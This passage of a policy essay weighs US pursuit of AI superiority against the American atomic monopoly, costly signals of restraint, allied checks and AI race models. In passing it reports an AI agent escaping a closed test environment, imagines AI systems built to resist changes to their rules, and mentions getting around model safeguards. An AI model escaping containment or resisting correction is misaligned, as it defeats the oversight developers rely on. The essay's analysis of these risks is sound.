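The history gives much more support to the other half of the objection, that weaker states will react to power they can't control. Soviet spies had been reporting on the Allied atomic work since 1941, and Stalin had started a small project of his own by 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) repeats an account in which Stalin told the project's leaders that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance and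 that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. The account is second-hand, but it fits what Stalin did. Although his country had lost about 27 million people in the war and suffered a famine in 1946 and 1947, the programme's leaders got nearly everything they asked for.

The American monopoly turned a modest Soviet nuclear programme into a national priority. It did not create the programme, much as American export controls did not create China's chip industry.

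Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. It could not save more because information was only part of the American advantage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 also listed stockpiles, factories, raw materials, skilled people and the experience of having made the weapons. The Soviet Union had to find its own uranium and build its own reactors, partly with prison labour.

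Even Britain, an American ally, reacted to the monopoly. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but Congress ended most atomic cooperation with Britain in August 1946. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, which Britain tested in 1952. Although they did not expect an American attack, they did not want to depend on the United States for protection or have no say in what it did. Some American allies now give a similar reason for wanting their own AI.

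### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The United States offered to end its monopoly. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would control the dangerous stages of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, so that no country could build bombs unnoticed. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this scheme as relying on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

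Moscow wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay that compares the episode with superintelligence, calls the American half of the bargain a "pinky promise" and says the haggling continued until the Soviet test.

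To Moscow, the plan meant admitting foreign inspectors and giving up its programme while the United States kept its bombs and know-how. American officials considered gestures that might have made the promise more believable. In October 1946 Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Baruch's team, analysed an immediate halt to bomb production. Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) recounts his worry that a well-publicised halt would damage international relations if the United States later resumed production. Production continued, and the stockpile grew from nine bombs to 13 over the next year.

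All of this happened despite interest in international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes of this kind can attract broad support. The American Joint Chiefs themselves advised in 1946, in a paper published by the Office of the Historian, that every effort must go into a control system because without one an atomic arms race was certain.

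The monopoly may not have caused the plan's failure, because Stalin might have refused any agreement that opened his country to inspection. *NSC 68* later concluded that effective control would require a change in the Soviet system. The episode is stronger evidence against the claim that a big lead makes a rival willing to make a deal. The United States had a larger advantage in nuclear weapons than it would ever have again, but the Soviet Union chose to catch up rather than accept the agreement the United States wanted.

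### A forecast that was four years out

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the Soviet test came far sooner than Washington had thought possible. That is true of most officials, but in 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, thought another country could catch up in three or four years. Groves preferred estimates of up to 20 years.

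The US government mostly planned on a longer monopoly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes Bushwacker, a 1948 plan for a war in 1952 that assumed the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. In September 1949, about three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for that test.

The American estimate of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb was therefore off by as many years as the monopoly lasted. Aschenbrenner's strategy depends on using a lead of one to three years before it disappears, and a government that misjudged its rival this badly could spend the whole lead thinking it had time to spare.

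The Soviet test ended the American monopoly but not American superiority. Even so, a rival can restore a check on a stronger power without catching up. The National Security Council paper NSC 68 estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, while American stockpiles in those years were 299 and 1,703. NSC 68 still treated 1954 as a year of disaster to be postponed, because 200 bombs could do terrible damage however many the United States had.

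### What carries over to AI

The monopoly supports the realist claim that rivals work to offset a leader's advantage. The Soviet Union made enormous sacrifices to end the imbalance, even though the United States made no serious attempt to exploit it, and succeeded much faster than Waltz expected the balance of power to return after the Cold War. The case weakens any suggestion that a democracy with a temporary advantage is bound to use it for conquest. It hardly tests the claim about how states behave when unchecked, because the Soviet army in the middle of Germany was a check on the United States.

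Several differences limit how far even these findings apply to AI. The American government owned the bombs, and after 1946 a civilian commission controlled the materials and the research. Private companies build today's AI and sell it to millions of customers. A president can't decide alone whether to share it with the world, and a monopoly would last only if several companies kept their secrets. Truman could also keep the bomb out of military custody by refusing one request, while AI can enter military and police work through thousands of ordinary contracts.

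An AI model is easier to copy than a bomb in one way, because a thief who takes its weights has the finished product, while Fuchs could pass on only a design. A rival can also learn a good deal from a model's outputs without stealing anything. But a country needs a great many chips to use a stolen model widely or to train its successor, so chips play something like the role of uranium and reactors. An AI monopoly could therefore last less than four years if it depended on secrecy, but longer if it depended on chip factories.

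During its monopoly, the United States made more of roughly the same weapon. Official totals imply an average yield of about 20 kilotons per bomb in 1945 and 25 in 1949. AI systems, unlike bombs, already help to build their successors, so a leader in AI might gain much more from a four-year head start than the United States did, and its rivals would have correspondingly more to fear.

The bomb was also nearly useless for anything except mass killing, which is why using it would have horrified many Americans. A government can use AI to spy on a foreign ministry, disable a port or sway an election without killing anyone. A later president might not feel the scruples that restrained Truman, because these options would seem much milder.

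Finally, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in those years and no reliable way to strike American cities or the plants that made the bombs. China and Russia now have nuclear weapons and can strike such targets. A leader in AI would therefore find them harder to coerce than the United States found Stalin, and they could interrupt an AI monopoly in ways that Stalin could not interrupt the nuclear one.

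## Could the leader bind itself well enough to reassure others?

In 1946 the Soviet Union would not rely on the American promise to give up the bomb. A state seeking decisive AI superiority would have to make a harder promise, that it will not abuse a power it does not yet have. Liberal scholars of international relations think a strong state can make its power acceptable to others by limiting it, and some historical evidence supports this view.

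### Strategic restraint after major wars

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) compares winning a major war to a windfall of power. The winner can dominate other states, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or try to build an order they will accept. To build that order, it must calm their fear that it will dominate or abandon them. Through what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, the leader ties itself and others into institutions that limit how and when it can use its strength. It gives up some immediate gains, and in return weaker states agree to rules that will still favour it after its power declines.

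Ikenberry compares this kind of self-binding to a constitution, which serves to "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winner can't use one term in office to keep power for good. Ikenberry finds traces of such restraint in the settlement after 1815, a failed attempt at it in 1919 and much more of it after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led in creating the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and an alliance with Japan. Its open political system also helped reassure foreign governments, which could watch Washington make policy and lobby to change it.

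Western Europe and Japan did not arm against the United States after the Soviet collapse, although its lead over the next state was the largest in three centuries. Ikenberry takes this as evidence for his account. He also argues that Western institutions reassured Soviet leaders enough for them to let a united Germany join NATO. This is his closest parallel to the AI case, because a rival accepted a large shift of power against itself without fighting. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so its leaders did not have to rely on Western restraint for their country's survival. China would have no such protection against a state with decisive AI superiority.

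### Institutions that the strong can leave

Waltz thought institutions had little force of their own. Powerful states create them, he argued, and they survive in their original form only while they serve those states' main interests. The Bretton Woods monetary system rested on an American promise to exchange dollars for gold. When the system no longer suited the United States, President Nixon withdrew the promise in 1971 without consulting his allies.

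Waltz also attributed Europe's acceptance of American leadership to a preference for a dominant power across the ocean over one next door. He quotes a European diplomat as saying, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." If that was the main reason, it offers little hope for relations with China, which is not looking for an outsider to keep its neighbours in order.

Ikenberry later conceded in *Power and liberal order* (2005) that the postwar bargain with Europe had placed only "minimal" restraints on American policy, and that without a rival it was unclear what would discipline American power. He still expected the United States to support common rules, partly because rules made while it was strong would protect it after it declined. Its officials would have a reason to cut back these commitments only if they thought American dominance would last forever. This is a problem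 for a superiority strategy because some of its supporters hope AI will keep the leader ahead permanently, and a leader that expects this has no future weakness to insure against.

Recent American policy fits Waltz's view better than Ikenberry's. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) describes how the United States has withdrawn from UN bodies and from climate and human-rights agreements, and dismantled its foreign aid agency. In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said the administration was actively trying to undermine the order the United States had led for 80 years. He expects NATO to survive because leaving it requires an act of Congress, although a president can weaken it without leaving. He also expects other governments' mistrust of the United States to outlast Trump, since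 they now know that a president like him can return.

Institutions seem to make it slower and harder for a strong state to change course. But the United States turned against these institutions while it still had a near-peer competitor and needed its allies. Institutions would probably restrain it less if it didn't need other states.

### What makes a promise believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to solve this problem for AI. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could, so that they don't launch a preventive attack. They argue that governments should compare restraint with other ways of averting such an attack, but don't claim that it is the best one.

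Realist critics see two obstacles to the leader binding itself, both greater than in ordinary diplomacy. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's wishes can also change, because new people take office or because the prospect of so much power changes the people already there.

Mere words cost nothing, so rivals learn little from them. Patell and Guest therefore look for costly signals, which are actions expensive enough either to show what a government wants or to change what it will want to do later. The forms differ in when the leader pays:

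- Tying hands means paying only if the leader breaks its word. For example, it could publicly promise to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and lose its reputation if it did otherwise.
- Sunk costs are paid at once, whatever happens later. The leader might spend heavily now on research to make AI models follow published rules.
- Instalment costs fall due later, again whatever happens. Paying for that research and for auditors year after year would be one.
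- Reducible costs are paid at once, but the leader gets them back by behaving well. It could place money or chips with a third party that would keep them if the leader attacked someone.

A foreclosure guarantee goes further than any of these by making trampling very difficult or impossible. The leader might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order.

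Damage to its reputation would do little to deter a state with decisive AI superiority from breaking its promises. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gains by it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, which matters little to a state that no longer needs their cooperation.

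### The arithmetic of restraint

In Patell and Guest's formal model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leader sends a signal and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains superiority and then chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose, for illustration, that exploiting it is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that each side would lose 3 in a preventive war.

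With tied hands, an aggressive leader that would gain 10 by breaking its promise keeps it if the penalty is at least 10. If the penalty is only 6, the leader breaks the promise and comes out 4 ahead. The promise doesn't show the rival which kind of leader it faces, because both kinds want to avoid a war and will make the promise. The rival's protection comes from the size of the penalty. Reducible costs have the same threshold, but the leader can lose chips or money even if no voter cares about its reputation.

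Sunk costs don't reassure others in the model. An aggressive leader that has already spent 6 can't recover it by behaving well, so it still gains 10 by exploiting its superiority. To deter such a leader from sending the signal, the sunk cost would have to exceed 13, the 10 it gains from domination plus the 3 it saves by avoiding war. A restrained leader would rather lose 3 in a war than spend 13 to prevent one. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore already have deterred the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

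Tied hands or reducible costs do reveal the leader's character in one unusual case, when an aggressive leader is so afraid of its rival catching up that it prefers a war now to leaving its superiority unused. Such a leader would refuse to make a promise if the penalty for breaking it were big enough, and the refusal would show that it is aggressive.

The model also implies a limit on how much doubt about future governments a rival can tolerate. The rival waits only while the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled is ten times as bad as war, the limit is 10%, which is low for a country that elects a president every four years.

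The limit is less strict than it looks, because in the model a preventive attack always works. If an attack works only half the time, the same reasoning raises the limit to 20%. The limit also matters only when the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive successor. A penalty of 10 or more would restrain that successor too, unless it valued domination even more highly.

Patell and Guest accept that nothing they propose would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain decisive superiority and use it for trampling, but they think real governments will be much less sure. A rival that saw a 30% chance of American superiority, and a 40% chance that the United States would then exploit it, would face a 12% risk of trampling. Cutting the second figure to 30% would lower the risk to 9%, below the 10% limit. Restraint also need not last forever if the rival expects to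 catch up. Under these conditions, several imperfect measures might together prevent a war that none could prevent alone.

### Could a rival see it, and could the leader undo it?

| Measure | What a rival could see | How the leader could undo it after gaining superiority | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty written into a model specification | The published text | Retrain the model | Very little |
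| Hardware limits | The chips, if it may inspect them | Make unrestricted chips | Years of development and some lost research |
| Internal approval rules | The rules, but rarely the practice | Issue new rules | Delay and paperwork |
| Stronger war-powers law | The law | Persuade Congress to repeal it, or ignore it | Slower use of force |
| Chips held abroad | The site and the chips | Seize or replace them | Dependence on the host country |
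| Weapons that work only in defence | Little without intrusive inspection | Build other weapons | Fewer military options |
| Automatic penalties | Little without intrusive inspection | Disable the trigger | Risk of a disastrous false alarm |

A model specification is a document describing how a developer wants its AI to behave. Adding respect for sovereignty to one would be so easy that it would reassure almost nobody. Users can get around a model's refusals, and whoever holds its weights can remove them with a little more training. China could read the specification online, but it would learn nothing from it about a model on a classified American network.

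Patell and Guest consider a much stronger version, in which American AI systems would always refuse to help with trampling. Since AI systems help to build their successors, each would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked this rule. Nobody knows how to make a model that reliable. Succeeding would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI system's goals when they get them wrong, and these systems would have to resist changes to the rule. Someone with bad intentions could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

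The leader could bind itself through limits built into the chips that run its AI. Engineers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms that could restrict what an AI system can do, but these may take several years to develop. Such limits would be harder to undo than written rules, because the leader would need factories and time to replace the chips. However, a rival would also want proof that the United States had no secret data centres full of ordinary chips, and providing it would mean letting foreigners track computing power across the country.

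Both approaches have trouble with inventions. An AI system that refuses to plan a first strike might still design a better sensor for tracking submarines, and an admiral could use the sensor without asking the AI. Restrictions broad enough to prevent this would also block a lot of valuable science.

Inside the government, officials could require an audit whenever someone removes a model's restrictions, and allow only a few people to use the unrestricted version. Patell and Guest also want more oversight of Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's arrangements for its most secret weapons. The defence secretary can currently waive normal reporting on a programme so that only a handful of people in Congress learn about it. Patell and Guest would forbid such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They admit that this reform might frighten rivals by suggesting that the weapons were coming.

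A war-powers law is easier for foreigners to observe, and a president cannot repeal it alone. Existing law requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of using force and to stop after 60 days without its approval. Administrations have avoided these limits, for instance by arguing that the bombing of Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities". Newer proposals have gaps that AI would widen. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within an hour. A covert attack could escape scrutiny for much longer, because the law lets presidents limit or delay what they tell Congress.

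A new law would be useful only if it covered both cases and required consultation beforehand. Even then, it would probably bind a president least when an easy victory was available, because Congress might approve.

### Penalties that don't depend on voters

Patell and Guest also discuss measures that they regard as speculative and far beyond what Washington would accept today. The most promising is probably to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Because American companies could still use the chips remotely, the arrangement could last indefinitely.

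This is better than depositing money for ten years, because an aggressive leader could wait to get its money back and attack the next day. But the deposit would have to grow with the leader's economy, since a stock of chips that would hurt to lose in 2027 might be negligible to a country that had multiplied its production by 2032. The leader might also try to capture the chips, but it would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same moment, because the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack.

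"Active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A missile that could fire only after an enemy attack would need to recognise an attack, and both sides would have reason to trick it. A missile that switched itself off on entering Chinese airspace would only need to detect its location, which is simpler. Such weapons would reassure China only if they made up most of the American arsenal.

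Under automatic degradation, a first strike by the leader would trigger the loss of something it values, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a milder automatic penalty, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A mistaken shutdown could do much more harm than a mistaken return of sanctions, because it could leave a country defenceless. An enemy that learned to fake the trigger could also cause a shutdown on purpose.

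### Allies as a check

A coalition might reassure others where promises cannot, if its members could stop the leader from acting. Waltz's history of alliances suggests that they could if the leader needed them. Before 1914, the main members of each European alliance were of similar strength, and losing one would have exposed the others to defeat, so each had to take its partners seriously. By contrast, when France left NATO's military command in 1966, during the Cold War, the balance with the Soviet Union barely moved, and American officials did not say that they would have to spend more on defence.

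An ally's refusal restrains the leader only if the leader has no good alternative to the ally's help. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, but the United States invaded from the south less than three weeks later.

Allies have almost no such power over AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The administration lifted the order within weeks, and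 Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*).

In August a draft American letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's AI framework, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica*. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026, in Global Times) cites a Reuters report that countries joining China's framework would be excluded from the American-led coalition. A partner that cannot threaten to go elsewhere has less influence over the leader. Ikenberry made the same point about unipolarity in general, arguing that it deprives weaker states of an exit.

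Allies have more control over chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. This gives allies power over how fast American AI can grow, but much less over how Washington uses the AI it already has. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries in protest at an American attack, the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would also have to consider the risk of American retaliation, since ASML needs American components and Taiwan needs American protection.

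Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power on its own can match American or Chinese AI, but that a group of them can preserve some freedom of choice. The United States could prevent this by dealing with each country separately. Ikenberry calls this arrangement "hub and spoke" and gives the example of Singapore, which supported the war on terrorism and received its own trade agreement. Members of such a coalition have a reason to please the leader but no way to outvote it.

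Allies would need control over how AI is used, as well as over its ingredients. A small Cold War precedent is the 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted between 1959 and 1963, which could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Britain had a veto over those missiles, but the United States had many other ways to deliver a bomb. A similar arrangement for AI would have to cover most of the systems capable of a disarming strike. Allies could hold some of the keys needed to run those systems, or host enough of the computing power to make a unilateral attack impractical.

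Even a genuine allied veto would protect the allies better than it would protect China, since Japan, for example, might well approve of American pressure on Beijing. Still, several governments would have to agree before the coalition attacked, and some of them sell a great deal to China. Beijing could reasonably consider such a coalition less dangerous than the United States alone, though it would also worry that the combined members would be harder to catch up with.

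### What has to come first

A rival decides whether to attack before the leader gains superiority, so a measure introduced afterwards cannot prevent that attack. The offers to share AI's benefits that Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose would come too late to prevent it.

Allied control over computing power and decisions has to come early because it depends on the leader still needing its allies. Once the United States could make the best chips without Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories, it would have little reason to give them that control. Inspections also need to start early, since foreign inspectors can count chips as they leave the factory much more easily than they can find a hidden stockpile later. Hardware limits take years to develop and would do little if the leader already had millions of unrestricted chips. Congress would have to pass a war-powers law while a first strike was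 still hypothetical.

Diplomacy, careful appointments and published model specifications can begin at any time and need constant renewal, but they rely on the leader's continuing goodwill.

The most reassuring measures would deny the United States much of the advantage that a superiority strategy is meant to win. Patell and Guest acknowledge that if a state verifiably prevents its AI from producing strategic capabilities, it arguably never gained decisive superiority. A government that insists on keeping the option of imposing its will can still lower the risk of attack by adding several partial limits, as long as its rivals remain unsure how far ahead it will get.

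## Is a balance between AI powers safer than one leader?

A superiority strategy could carry all these dangers and still be the best available policy if the alternatives were worse. Its critics mostly propose either a balance, in which the United States and China both have powerful AI and neither can dictate to the other, or an agreement that stops both from building the most dangerous systems. Not every realist would prefer these alternatives.

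### Realists who would seek dominance

John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a great power can't know how much strength it will need in ten or twenty years, so it should gain more whenever it can at an acceptable cost. In his theory, which he calls offensive realism, the safest state is one that dominates the others. Defensive realists, including Waltz and Stephen Walt, think a bid for dominance usually backfires because it drives other states to arm themselves and ally against the state that makes it.

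Mearsheimer thought that no state could dominate the whole world, mainly because sending an army across an ocean to conquer another great power is so hard. He allowed one unlikely exception, for a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects AI to provide a similar advantage. An offensive realist who agreed with him about the technology would have good reason to want the United States to gain it first.

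Offensive realism gives limited support to a superiority strategy. Mearsheimer expected the rivals of a state seeking superiority to go to great lengths to build nuclear forces that could survive an attack. He also counted five modern attempts to dominate a region. The United States succeeded in the Western Hemisphere, but Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan were all defeated. He has long opposed American efforts to spread democracy by force, so his theory offers no support to people who want superiority for that purpose.

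Walt's version of defensive realism explains how he can want the United States to stay strong and still warn against dominance. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that states balance against threats more than against power as such. How threatening a state looks depends on its total strength, its proximity, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. A country can therefore have the best AI in the world without alarming everyone. But a plan to use that AI to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents would make the country look much more capable of attack and much more aggressive.

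Both schools expect other states to resist, but they differ mostly on whether the resistance will succeed. Mearsheimer's advice suits an AI lead that becomes decisive before other states can react. The evidence on submarines, interceptors and the copying of models suggests that a lead would take longer to become decisive, at least for the next several years, which would make Walt's advice the better fit.

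### Better a democracy than the Chinese Communist Party

Many supporters of a superiority strategy could accept most of Waltz's argument but reply that it doesn't help them choose. If AI is going to make somebody dominant, they would rather it be a democracy than the Chinese Communist Party.

People who would rather see the United States lead in AI than China have good evidence for that preference. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitored communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. China has also exported such technology to other autocrats. The United States has done much harm abroad, but Americans can report it, sue over it and vote out the people responsible. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better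 than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stays liberal and democratic.

The reply depends much more on its premise that AI will make someone dominant than on the comparison between the two possible rulers. If nuclear deterrence survives and the follower stays only a few months behind, AI may not make anyone dominant, and the United States wouldn't need to dominate China to avoid being dominated by it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned, after 2021 and 2022, into concern about China in particular, and about the "unspecified advantages" it might gain by reaching AGI first. Only the prospect of China ruling the world could justify seeking dominance to prevent it, and until someone specifies those advantages, it is hard to tell whether China would gain that much power or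 just have better models for a while.

The reply also depends on the winner remaining a democracy, which is doubtful if a handful of people controlled the AI. And its comparison of an American victory with a Chinese one ignores the dangers of the race itself. Whichever country was ahead, war would be a disaster, and so would loss of control, meaning AI that acts in ways its developers did not intend and can't stop.

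Chinese leaders can reason the same way. They presumably think their own dominance would be better than America's, and if both governments act on that belief, they will race each other for AI superiority.

### Waltz's case for two powers

Waltz thought that a world with two great powers was safer than one with several. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), and again in the 1979 book, he argued that each of two superpowers always knows where its main danger lies and watches its rival everywhere, so neither can gain much unnoticed. Each also depends mostly on its own strength, so a reckless ally can't easily drag it into a war the way Austria-Hungary helped drag in Germany in 1914. Waltz admitted that two such rivals tend to overreact to each other. He thought miscalculation was worse, because it can lead to a general war, while overreaction leads to extra spending and limited wars.

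In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2012), Kenneth Waltz argued that Israel's nuclear monopoly had long destabilised the Middle East and that an Iranian bomb would probably steady it. "Power, after all, begs to be balanced," he wrote. By the same reasoning, if the United States is going to have superintelligence, China should have it too, though hardly anyone in Washington would accept that.

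The Cold War is the main evidence for Waltz's view, since the superpowers never fought each other directly. But it is only one rivalry, and it may have ended well partly by luck. President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis becoming a nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers.

During the Cold War, once each superpower had a second-strike force, extra warheads added little, so either side could fall behind without losing its security. An AI balance might lack this feature, because AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops mattering. Amodei warned in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), that a world with two AI powers "would not necessarily be balanced indefinitely". He thought that even if both powers had equally good AI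 systems, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and its industrial base might then give it a commanding lead in everything.

This worry is reasonable for a world in which AI alone determines who is stronger. But as long as nuclear deterrents work, Waltz's balance can survive quite large differences in AI capability. It would fail only if one side's AI threatened the other's second-strike force.

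### A close race and time for safety

Waltz's argument is about war between states, and it is little help in assessing the danger of a weapon that might act on its own. A balance could make that danger worse if, as Anthropic fears, a close race pressures developers to neglect safety.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses how cautious to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its caution. The model also has a number for enmity, which measures how much a team minds its rival winning safely. At 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If two teams can both see how far ahead the leader is, the leader's caution works out as

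caution = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more cautious than this, the other team would do better to cut its own safety measures and overtake.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. The leader can set caution at only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the risk to 60%, which supports Anthropic's argument, but halving enmity to 0.5 instead would reduce it by the same amount. A superiority strategy lengthens the lead but also raises enmity by giving the loser more to fear. If it doubled both, from a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 to a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader would be no more cautious than before.

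Real leaders may be less careful than those in the model, where a team can use a spare lead only for safety. President Trump has used the American lead as a reason against new rules, and American companies race one another as well as China. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". The rivals best placed to benefit from the pause were other American companies, so a longer lead over China would not have reduced OpenAI's disadvantage.

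Amodei has thought for some time that a country leading in AI should use part of its lead to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he imagined the United States being two years ahead and using six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He called this his best guess and added that it might be futile. The idea is sound within limits, because a country two years ahead can slow down by six months and remain 18 months ahead.

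In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well. The current American lead of about eight months would cover at most two thirds of the first year, and using it all would leave the United States with no lead. Even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would only just be enough. If Amodei is right about the time required, the United States also has to slow China, either by restricting its access to chips or by agreement.

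### When racing stops paying

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race even if it took the dangers seriously. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government concerned above all with national survival would consider these outcomes equally bad, so it would choose the 10% risk and build, even though doing so also risks everyone else's survival.

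The example leaves out the risk that racing starts a war. If racing adds an independent risk w of a war that is just as bad, the chance of escaping both disasters is 0.9 × (1 − w). Holding back gives an 80% chance of escape. Racing is therefore worse than holding back if w is more than 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%.

Any equally bad outcome that racing makes more likely counts towards the 11%. A 5% risk of war, a 5% risk that China wins the race anyway and a 2% risk that a small group seizes power at home would together be just enough, bringing the total risk from racing to 20.4%. These numbers don't seem far-fetched. Oscar Delaney's rough estimates implied a 17% chance that China would attack effectively and the United States would refuse to back down, though many such conflicts would fall well short of national destruction.

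Whether racing is worth the risk of war depends largely on the chance that China builds superintelligence first. If that chance is 50%, racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than a 44% risk of war. If China is certain to build superintelligence and use it for domination, almost any risk is worth taking. The case for racing therefore relies heavily on the claim that somebody will dominate. The United States also has some control over China's chances. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, so they would probably slow down if the United States held back.

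The 10% risk of losing control in Katzke and Futerman's example is probably too low for the situation they describe. They argue that AI could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because slower progress would let other states keep up or intervene. But developers are also most likely to lose control when progress is that fast, since safety methods that worked on one generation of AI may fail on the next and nobody would have time to invent new ones. If the risk of losing control were 20% or more, racing would not be worthwhile in their example even with no risk of war.

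Treating loss of control and foreign domination as equally bad also favours racing. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped to lead the Manhattan Project and said that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Racing can be the worse choice even for people with a much less extreme view than Compton's. If China also had a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, racing would be worse for anyone who thinks that loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. If China were much more careless and had a 30% chance of losing control, the threshold would rise to 3.5 times. Most people would surely consider human extinction more than 3.5 times as bad as living under a foreign dictatorship, but a government that ranks its own survival above everything else might not.

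### A race as a problem of trust

In the example, the United States treats China's behaviour as a fixed 20%. But each government's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do, and game theory has two simple ways to describe this.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the nuclear arms race as a standard example but argues that AI is different. Katzke and Futerman also think AI is different. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint to any other outcome, including racing alone, but prefers to race if the other races. Either joint restraint or a race is therefore stable once each side expects it.

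The payoffs below are adapted from one of their illustrations to fit that definition. Each pair lists the value to the United States first and the value to China second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, its expected value from holding back is 10q, and its expected value from racing is 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so it can be the better choice even if Washington thinks China will very probably cheat.

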